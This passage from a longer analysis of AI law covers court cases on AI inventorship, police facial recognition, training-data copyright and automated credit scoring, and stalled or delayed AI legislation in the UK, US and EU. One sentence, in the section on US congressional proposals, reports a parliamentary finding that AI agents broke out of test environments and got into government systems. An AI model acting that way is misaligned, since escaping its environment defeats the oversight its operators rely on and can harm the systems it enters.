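Stephen Thaler lost a similar argument about patents in Britain before he lost his American copyright case. In 2018 he applied for two British patents, on a food container and a flashing light, and named his machine DABUS as the inventor. The Intellectual Property Office told him that an inventor had to be a person and treated the applications as withdrawn. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously agreed with the Office.

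Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, started from the Patents Act 1977, which defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". He concluded that the Act, read as a whole, required the inventor to be a human being. As a fallback, Thaler argued that he owned whatever his machine produced, as the owner of a tree owns its fruit. Kitchin rejected this because the rule concerns physical things, and an invention is not one.

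The Court did not consider whether the law should allow patents on things that machines devise, or whether Parliament should widen the meaning of "inventor". Kitchin treated both as questions of policy. The government had consulted the public on them in 2021 and decided the following year not to change the Act.

This is deference only in a weak sense, because the judges answered every question the parties needed answered and had no power to rewrite the Act. One judge in the court below, Colin Birss, agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor. But he thought that, under the Act, the Office should have let the applications proceed because Thaler had honestly named what he believed had devised the inventions. Thaler's defeat did not leave an injured person without a remedy, and it kept two designs free for anyone to use. How much a person must contribute when AI does much of the inventing matters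 more to companies, but Kitchin said only that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had named himself as the inventor and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

### Facial recognition in Cardiff and London

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, was in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 when South Wales Police were testing live facial recognition. Cameras on a police van filmed passers-by, and software measured their faces and compared them with a watchlist. The software alerted an officer if it found a likely match and otherwise deleted the measurements almost at once. Bridges came across the cameras again in March 2018, while protesting outside an arms fair. The force may have scanned about half a million faces in some fifty deployments, and nearly all of them belonged to people the police had no interest in.

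No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. Bridges, supported by the campaign group Liberty, sought judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled for him on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

The first was privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the Human Rights Act makes enforceable in British courts, lets the state interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". That requires rules clear enough to limit officials' discretion. The police relied on their general powers, data protection law, a government code on surveillance cameras and their own policies. The judges accepted that such a combination could be enough without a new statute, but these rules did not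 settle who could go on a watchlist or where the police could put the cameras. One watchlist category covered anyone the force wanted intelligence about. The judges found that on both points "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers".

Bridges also won on the force's assessment of the privacy risks, which was inadequate for the same reasons, and on the public sector equality duty. This duty, in the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people of different races and sexes. South Wales Police had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not disclose its training data, for commercial reasons. The judges found this understandable but held that the force still had to meet its own duty. This kind of secrecy was the governance gap in the example of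 the refused loan, and the Court of Appeal dealt with it by making the buyer responsible for finding out whether the software is biased.

Bridges lost on proportionality, or whether the benefits of the cameras outweighed the intrusion. The judges compared the benefits with the effect on him alone, which they considered slight, and refused to multiply that effect by the number of other people scanned. They declared on other grounds that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully. Bridges had not asked for damages. The force rewrote its policies and later went back to using the cameras. It and London's Metropolitan Police also commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which reported in 2023 that there was no statistically significant difference between racial groups at the setting the forces used, but that there were more false matches of Black people at lower settings. Neither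 force had that information when Bridges sued.

The later challenge was to the Metropolitan Police, whose cameras misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge station in February 2024. Officers held him in the street and asked for his fingerprints, although he showed them identity documents. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy failed the test in *Bridges* because the kinds of location it permitted, including crime hotspots and routes to them, covered so much of London that officers could still use the cameras almost anywhere they chose.

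The High Court dismissed their claim in April 2026. The Metropolitan Police had written its policy after *Bridges*, with the two questions about watchlists and locations in mind, and the judges found its limits on discretion sufficient. Under *Bridges*, then, the police can meet the standard by improving their own rules, and a court will check the result. The standard matters for a force with vague policies, but it does not decide how much of a city the police may scan. If a court had required a statute, Parliament would have had to consider that question.

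### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs to newspapers and advertisers, sued the London company Stability AI in 2023. It alleged that Stability had copied millions of pictures from Getty's websites to train Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Many people expected the case to decide whether training a model on copyrighted work requires the owner's permission under UK law. The case went to trial before High Court judge Joanna Smith in June 2025, but Getty dropped its training claim shortly before closing arguments.

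Smith (2025), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, recorded that Getty dropped its claim about training because UK copyright law covers copying done in the UK, and Getty accepted that there was no evidence that Stability had trained the model there. The copying took place on rented cloud computers abroad. Getty also dropped its complaint about particular images the model had produced, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them, which gave Getty most of what it wanted. Smith wrote that it was "no part of this court's task" to consider abandoned issues.

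Getty still had a claim for secondary infringement. This part of copyright law deals with people who import or sell infringing copies that somebody else has made, such as a shop that sells pirated discs. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 also covers an imported article if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty's argument went as follows:

1. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are an "article".
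2. Making the weights involved copying Getty's photographs, as both sides agreed.
3. If Stability had done that copying in the UK, it would have infringed copyright.
4. The weights are therefore an "infringing copy", and Stability imported them when people in the UK downloaded the model.

This argument did not require Getty to show that the weights contained any of its photographs, and Getty did not claim that they did.

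Stability replied that an article must be a physical object, but Smith disagreed. When Parliament passed the Act, people stored electronic copies on media such as floppy disks, but she applied the principle that a statute is "always speaking", meaning that courts should read it in the light of later changes. She concluded that an electronic copy in cloud storage could be an infringing copy, and therefore an article. She found it hard to believe that Parliament had meant copyright owners to lose protection whenever storage technology improved.

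She then ruled against Getty on the second question, whether these weights were an infringing copy. The weights encoded statistical patterns learned from the photographs but did not store the photographs. One training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, some sixty thousand times as much as the 3.44-gigabyte file of weights. *The UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision*, a note by the law firm Sidley, explains that using infringing copies to create something does not make the thing created an infringing copy. Smith had also discussed a 2004 ruling that a computer's memory chip is an infringing copy for the fraction of a second in which it holds a pirated work, but the model "has never consisted of or contained a copy" of Getty's works.

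The ruling would protect any model whose weights do not contain the works used to train it, whatever the model produces. It leaves open what happens when weights do contain a work. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can memorise a picture and generate an almost identical one, most likely when the training data contained many copies of the original. But there was no evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's pictures. Getty won a small part of its case on trade marks, because some versions of the model had produced images with imitations of its watermarks.

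In a December 2025 ruling in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith (2025) dismissed the claims Getty had abandoned, because they had gone all the way to closing arguments "at vast expense". She required the order to record that Getty had abandoned them, so that nobody could later suggest, in the UK or elsewhere, that she had decided them. She gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement, which she called a novel and important point that no court had considered before.

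The Court of Appeal was due to hear the appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and had not given judgment by early December. The law firm Burges Salmon describes the main question as whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid UK copyright law simply by training abroad and then releasing the weights in the UK. The judges would also come close to deciding the abandoned question, because Getty's claim depends on whether the same training would have been unlawful in the UK. But a company that keeps its weights on foreign servers and gives British customers access over the internet could still argue that it has imported nothing.

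*AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (University of London, 2026) concludes that UK copyright law will not reach companies that train their models outside the UK. That is right as the law stands after Smith's ruling, and the government's plans for copyright and AI are unsettled. Photographers can still rely on the law of the country where the copying happened and sue there, as Getty has done in the United States, but this is expensive for a photographer who works alone.

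### When is a credit score a decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The rule is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it, because each can say that the other made the decision.

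In Germany, a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. She complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which declined to act, and she challenged that refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The court paused the case and asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision.

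SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice rejected this in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It gave "decision" a broad meaning and held that calculating the score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were concerned about a gap in legal protection. If the lender alone made the decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, and not from SCHUFA, which did.

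Judge Lin reached a similar result in *Mobley v. Workday*, but her rulings bind no other judge, whereas the ruling in *SCHUFA* binds courts in all 27 EU member states. The Court of Justice left the court in Wiesbaden to decide how far lenders depend on the score and whether German law authorises the scoring, which the Court of Justice doubted. A credit agency can avoid the ruling if it can show that its customers give real weight to other factors.

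After *SCHUFA* established whom an applicant can ask, the Court of Justice decided in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) what the applicant should be told. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer known as CK a contract costing ten euros a month, after an automated credit check by the company that became Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court held that the company had not given CK enough information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so, and CK went back to court.

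In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to CK's data to reach the result. The company could, for example, tell applicants how different data would have changed the result. An applicant who learns that a longer credit history would have been enough can check whether the company recorded their history correctly. A complicated formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it, but the company does not have to describe every step.

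The judges also ruled that a company claiming that an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. South Wales Police and its supplier had no such procedure, and the force went without the information.

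The Court of Justice took almost three years to answer the question in CK's case, and by then the phone contract, at ten euros a month, can hardly have mattered. But the ruling applies to every automated decision of this kind in the EU.

### Song lyrics in Munich

Copyright has been harder for European courts, partly because they disagree about what a model contains. On 11 November 2025, a week after Smith's judgment in *Getty*, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters. OpenAI had used the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in training its models, and ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts.

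OpenAI argued that its models store patterns instead of texts, and that users are responsible for what ChatGPT writes in reply to their prompts. The Munich judges held that the models contained the lyrics, because simple prompts could bring them back out. Storing the lyrics as probabilities still counted as reproduction, which EU law reserves to the author "by any means and in any form". The judges also held OpenAI responsible for the output, since it had chosen the training data and the users had only asked for a song.

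EU law also has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text and data to find patterns. The Munich judges accepted that it can cover copying in preparation for training, but held that it does not cover memorising a whole text, which goes further than analysis and harms the songwriter's chance to earn from the work. They ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and to pay damages.

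The two rulings look contradictory mostly because the evidence differed. The songwriters could show that the model reproduced their lyrics, while Getty did not allege that the weights contained its photographs. Smith and the Munich judges both asked whether the work was in the model. If Getty had shown that Stable Diffusion had memorised one of its pictures, Smith's reasoning would have given her no obvious ground for ruling against Getty on that picture. The *GEMA* judgment was open to appeal when the court issued it, and the Munich judges did not refer the question to the Court of Justice.

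### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice came from Hungary. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google in Budapest because the Gemini chatbot had answered users' questions with material from the publisher's articles, including one about a singer's plan to put dolphins in Lake Balaton. EU law gives press publishers their own right over online uses of their publications. The Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions in April 2025, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The judges held a hearing in March 2026, according to the timeline at Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

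On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the training questions. An advocate general is a member of the Court who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, and they are free to reject it. According to the Court's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered the questions hypothetical. He found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in any case he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication, so it could not breach this particular right.

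In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) advised the judges not to answer the training questions, but answered them himself. He concluded that the exception for text and data mining generally permits the use of protected works to train language models. He justified answering by his role of assisting the Court, but warned that some of his views on the hypothetical matters were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. American judges also gave advice that went beyond their narrow decisions in *Moody* and *Kadrey*. If the Court follows Szpunar's advice not to answer, the EU will have no binding ruling on training, but developers will quote his opinion wherever publishers sue them.

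His advice on the chatbot's answers is less favourable to Google. Gemini can search the web when it answers a question and build its reply from the pages it finds. The publisher's right protects the way an article is written but not the news in it, so Gemini may report that a singer wants dolphins in the lake. Szpunar would find an infringement of the reproduction right if the reply recognisably reuses the article's form of expression to the point where the reader no longer needs to open the article. It would also matter whether the chatbot had obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. The provider would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business model, or if it had not taken credible and effective measures to prevent it.

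That last condition would hold chatbot providers to the same standard wherever they trained their models. Szpunar also concluded that the EU can apply the publishers' right to these answers without exceeding its territorial jurisdiction. The court in *Getty* could not set such a standard because Getty had dropped its claim over the model's output.

Some scholars wanted the Court to say as little as possible. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* called the reference factually murky and urged the judges to be cautious. The academics behind it feared that a rash decision could push Europe into a licensing economy dominated by non-European multinationals, without solving the problems of consent and payment for creators. Sunstein made much the same case for minimalism in writing about speech on the early internet. Such caution is reasonable on the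 question of training, because nobody had established how Google trained its model, but less so on the chatbot's answers, which anyone can read. The judges were still deliberating in early December 2026.

### Does a statute make the difference?

The Court of Justice may decide more because EU legislation gives it more to interpret. *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* both support this explanation. The GDPR's provisions on automated processing already contained the words "decision" and "meaningful information", so the judges could read those words broadly without inventing a new right. American judges also had a statute to interpret in the recommendation cases, but that statute, Section 230, is meant to keep claims out of court.

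*Bridges* shows that courts can decide such cases without a statute about the technology. The Court of Appeal found breaches of the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act, none of which mentions live facial recognition. Most of the legislation it applied consists of general duties on public bodies. The same year, in February 2020, the District Court of The Hague similarly stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined official records to pick out people likely to commit benefit fraud, because the law behind it was too opaque to satisfy Article 8 of the European Convention. The rulings in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet* do not rest on the EU's AI Act either, and the EU has postponed that Act's main duties for high-risk systems.

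The Human Rights Act and the equality duty bind the police but, unlike the GDPR, they do not normally bind a supermarket that scans its customers' faces. Those customers would have to rely on data protection law and the ordinary ban on discrimination. *Bridges* therefore offers little guidance on how a British court would treat a private company such as SCHUFA.

The wording of the law cannot fully explain the difference, because the UK kept the GDPR, including Article 22, when it left the EU, yet the leading rulings on automated decisions came from the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. The way a case gets to court probably matters as much. OQ and CK each began with a complaint to a regulator, which costs nothing, and a local judge could then refer the question directly to the Court of Justice. Unlike the US Supreme Court, the Court of Justice cannot choose its cases and must answer any question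 properly before it. In England, a claimant who loses may have to pay the other side's costs, and a point may need two appeals to reach the Supreme Court. Bridges had a campaign group's support. Getty could afford a three-week trial, but as a private claimant it could also drop the question that others wanted answered.

British judges may take *SCHUFA* into account, but it does not bind them, because the Court of Justice decided it after the UK left the EU. In 2025 Parliament replaced Article 22 with rules that allow companies to make more decisions by software alone, as long as people can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. A British applicant making OQ's argument would now have to rely on a weaker law.

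## Where have legislatures stalled, and where have they acted?

Critics say that legislators in the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU have all stalled, but they have done so in different ways. The British government promised a law for the companies that build the most powerful AI systems but never introduced a bill. It was still promising one in 2025, when Parliament loosened the rules on automated decisions. In the United States, the House of Representatives voted to stop the states from regulating AI but wrote no national rules to replace theirs. After the Senate refused, the president pursued much the same aim by executive order. The EU passed a comprehensive AI Act in 2024, then postponed the duties that matter most to people whom software turns down for a job or a loan.

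A job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program can rely on general discrimination law in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, but AI-specific rules vary. The UK has hardly any. Colorado replaced its AI law before it ever took effect. The EU has published duties in its Official Journal, but applicants can't benefit from them until December 2027.

### The British bill that never came

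Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised "binding regulation" on the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, was vaguer, promising only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The manifesto also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, which Parliament made a crime in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

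Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has sponsored his own AI bill, recalls in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026) that ministers had suggested a draft of the government's AI bill would be ready by the end of 2024, but no draft appeared. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had decided on a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year. That tied a law aimed at a handful of AI developers to the bitter dispute over copyright. In September, when Liz Kendall was about to take over from Kyle, City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that the government had not even published a consultation.

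The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 did not mention an AI bill. According to SCL's *King’s Speech 2026* (2026), the closest measure was a plan for a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products in real conditions under supervision. The programme did include legislation covering facial recognition, although neither the Court of Appeal in *Bridges* nor the High Court in the Metropolitan Police case had required such legislation.

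Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister later in 2026, and his government came closer to regulating AI developers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, that the government could not rely only on the companies to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. In a Cabinet Office press release of the same day, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government also promised to look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses under the bill.

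A week later the government tabled an amendment, and accounts of it differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation (rules that ministers make under powers in an Act). The commentator Elle Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that its reach was much broader. If an energy company relied on an AI model, she wrote, the developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect it, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing. She also complained that Parliament would probably have a single day to scrutinise the clause.

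Both accounts could be accurate, because a clause can grant a wide power that ministers plan to use narrowly. Until ministers write the detailed rules, developers face a possible judge and possible penalties but have no standard to meet. The bill had not become law by 30 November.

By then, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, had pointed out that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models, any duty to report incidents and any power to halt a release. The committee's Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs recommended several kinds of law together, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

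Burnham answered with principles. On 27 November hackers attacked the computer systems of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and the government believes that AI tools helped them. Three days later, in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), he told senior MPs that he wanted international agreement on four points:

- humans keep control of AI and can step in when it goes wrong;
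- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how well developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) calls the intended agreement the "Manchester Compact" and places it at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. It also announces a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and points to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. The second and third points match duties the committee thought the UK lacked. Burnham asked companies to accept them voluntarily.

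Britain will put international agreement on AI regulation ahead of any dedicated law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The plan depends heavily on Washington, and a White House official had already said that the United States would press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026).

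On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out a frontier AI law, and with it any legal duty to let independent experts test models before release. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his reason: developers might respond by withholding their newest models from Britain. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports that he said in the same interview that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. His position is hard to reconcile with the October amendment. If Smith has read it correctly, Reynolds's government was asking Parliament for powers over foreign developers six weeks earlier. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which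 risks they should address.

### Copyright without a proposal

The copyright plan that had helped delay the AI bill also collapsed. Under present UK law, developers may analyse copyrighted works by computer without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on four options: leaving the law alone, requiring a licence in every case, letting anyone analyse works freely, or letting anyone analyse them unless the owner objects (DLA Piper, 2026). The government preferred the last option.

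Writers, musicians and artists were furious. The House of Lords repeatedly tried to add protections for them to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, but the Commons kept removing those protections. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026) describes the compromise, in which the government promised an economic assessment of the options and a report on how developers use copyrighted works. Wilkins (2026), in *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*, counts 11,520 responses to the consultation. Of those who used the online form, 88 per cent wanted to require a licence in every case and 3 per cent supported the government's preference.

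In its report of 18 March 2026, the government abandoned its preferred option without choosing another, saying that the evidence was thin and that other countries' laws were diverging. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) expected more information-gathering on licensing and transparency. For now, the judges hearing the *Getty* appeal will do more than Parliament to determine how developers may use British photographs.

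### The Senate vote and the president's order

In the United States, Congress has stalled, but the states have passed many AI laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover frontier developers.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without setting federal standards to replace them. Under Senate rules, budget bills may deal only with money, so senators rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband funds. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. She then decided that the exceptions were too weak and moved to remove the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

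The opposition was weaker than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's chief sponsor, voted to remove it after the deal failed, and others presumably did so for the same reason. But a second attempt to pre-empt state laws, through the annual defence bill, failed that December, so Congress has never imposed a general ban on state AI laws.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same state laws. He directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also threatened some states with the loss of broadband money and asked for a draft law that would pre-empt the state laws but leave certain subjects, including child safety, to the states.

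A president cannot override a state law by executive order. Only the Constitution, an act of Congress or a valid rule made under such an act can do that, so the states' laws stayed in force until a court blocked them or a legislature changed them. The order also did not shield companies from ordinary lawsuits. People could still sue over defective design, according to the commentary in Bloomberg Government.

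One possible legal ground for the Justice Department's challenges was the rule that a state may not burden interstate trade too heavily, which courts derive from the Constitution's commerce clause. The Supreme Court weakened that rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. By the same reasoning, a state can probably require a company in another state to test its hiring software.

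### What happened to Colorado's law

Colorado had gone further than any other state. Governor Jared Polis signed its AI Act in May 2024 with open misgivings. The law covered software that plays a large part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Developers and users of that software had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Users also had to assess the software's impact, tell people they were using it and offer a way to appeal its decisions. The law would have helped Anna, the tenant whose judge found that a software firm was neither a landlord nor a landlord's agent, because it applied to the firm directly. But she could not have sued under it, because only the state's attorney general could enforce it.

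The Act was due to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025, legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026 after failing to agree on changes that companies and the governor had requested. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech. The Justice Department joined the case later that month. It argued that the Act pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex, because it required them to avoid unequal outcomes but exempted efforts to increase diversity.

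In May, before any judge had ruled on these constitutional arguments, Colorado's legislators replaced the Act. The new version, due to start in January 2027, requires companies to tell people when software helps make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result and offer a human review. It drops the general duty to prevent discrimination, which was the state's most ambitious rule. Under the four-part test, the new law strengthens the information a rejected applicant receives but removes the AI-specific standard, leaving older discrimination law to supply one. The federal lawsuit was probably not the only cause, since local businesses had wanted a narrower law from the beginning.

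### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has acted on some narrow problems. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. By early December 2026, members had also put forward three proposals to regulate frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the House's 2025 ban would have removed state rules without adding federal ones.

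The proposals differ in what developers would have to do. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company might learn what the regulator considered dangerous only when the regulator stepped in. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. That puts the burden on the company, and it would work only if the regulator could judge new models well enough that approval was not a formality and fast enough that it did not block releases.

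The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft, and the only one of the three for which Transformer identifies a Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The British MPs' report mentions AI agents that broke out of test environments and got into government systems. Victims of such a break-in would have a clear claim under this rule. It would help the widow in the Florida State University case less, because a person fired the gun. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

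Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Most of its detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems, including software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Providers of these systems must use suitable data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and a voluntary code of practice helps developers follow them.

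In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and so were the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk. Many member states had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to start.

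| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people | None | 2 December 2026 |

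Each month of delay adds to the number of high-risk systems that will stay outside the rules after 2027. The AI Act generally covers a high-risk system that is already on the market only if its maker later changes the design significantly. A company that sells a credit-scoring program in the autumn of 2027 can therefore avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the program largely unchanged, though public authorities must bring their older systems into line by 2030.

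Under the GDPR, an applicant in Vienna can still demand an explanation of an automated refusal, but the provider's duty to check its data for bias before anyone applies has not yet taken effect. This gap matters most where applicants don't suspect anything, because a right to an explanation helps only those who ask for one.

### Liability in the EU

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for people who sue over harm caused by AI. A directive is an EU law that member states must write into their own law. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the proposal would have helped them by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output, unless the company showed otherwise.

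The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement between Parliament and the member states. Axel Voss, the German member steering it through Parliament, objected strongly and blamed industry lobbying. The announcement came on the same day that the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, denied that American pressure had influenced the decision and said the aim was to help European companies compete. The timing is weak evidence of American influence, especially as several governments had doubted from the start that the directive was necessary.

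They could point to the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 and which applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It replaces a directive of 1985 and imposes strict liability. It settles three matters that American claimants still have to argue about:

- Software, including AI, is a product.
- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the maker refuses.
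- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, when the claimant shows that this is likely.

Judge Conway had to decide for herself whether Character.AI was a product, but a French or Italian court will be able to start from the directive. It covers harm including death and medically recognised psychological injury, so parents in the position of Megan Garcia or the Raines could use it. If the developer is outside the EU, they could sue the importer or the developer's EU representative.

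However, the directive leaves some of the hardest cases uncovered. Its preamble treats software as a product, but not information. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice ruled against a reader who had followed an Austrian newspaper's tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. The Court held that wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, much as the American judges had held in the case of the mushroom encyclopedia. A chatbot's maker will argue that its replies are advice too, and the claimant will answer that the software that produced them was badly designed.

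The directive also does not provide compensation for discrimination or a refused loan. The AI Liability Directive would have helped people with those claims, and without it they must prove fault under the law of their own country. If a member state is late in writing the directive into national law, a claimant generally cannot rely on it against a private company.

### Reasons for waiting

British ministers mainly argue that regulation could put the country's access to AI at risk. Britain does not make leading general-purpose models, so it depends on companies elsewhere. Reynolds thinks having rules but no companies to regulate would be as bad as having companies but no rules. Constantin adds that officials fear the government's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

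There is some evidence for the worry. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no AI law at the time, so avoiding one did not secure access. The EU's heavier rules may explain at most the four-point difference between it and the UK, and data protection or competition law may account for part of that. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replies that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The market is large enough that companies might accept modest terms, though nobody has tested how much they would accept.

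Burnham supplied evidence against the idea that developers would flee. In a transcript of his exchange with Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister recalls some people in the AI companies telling him that governments needed to intervene. Saying so in a private call is easier than accepting a statute, but it suggests that not all the companies would resist one.

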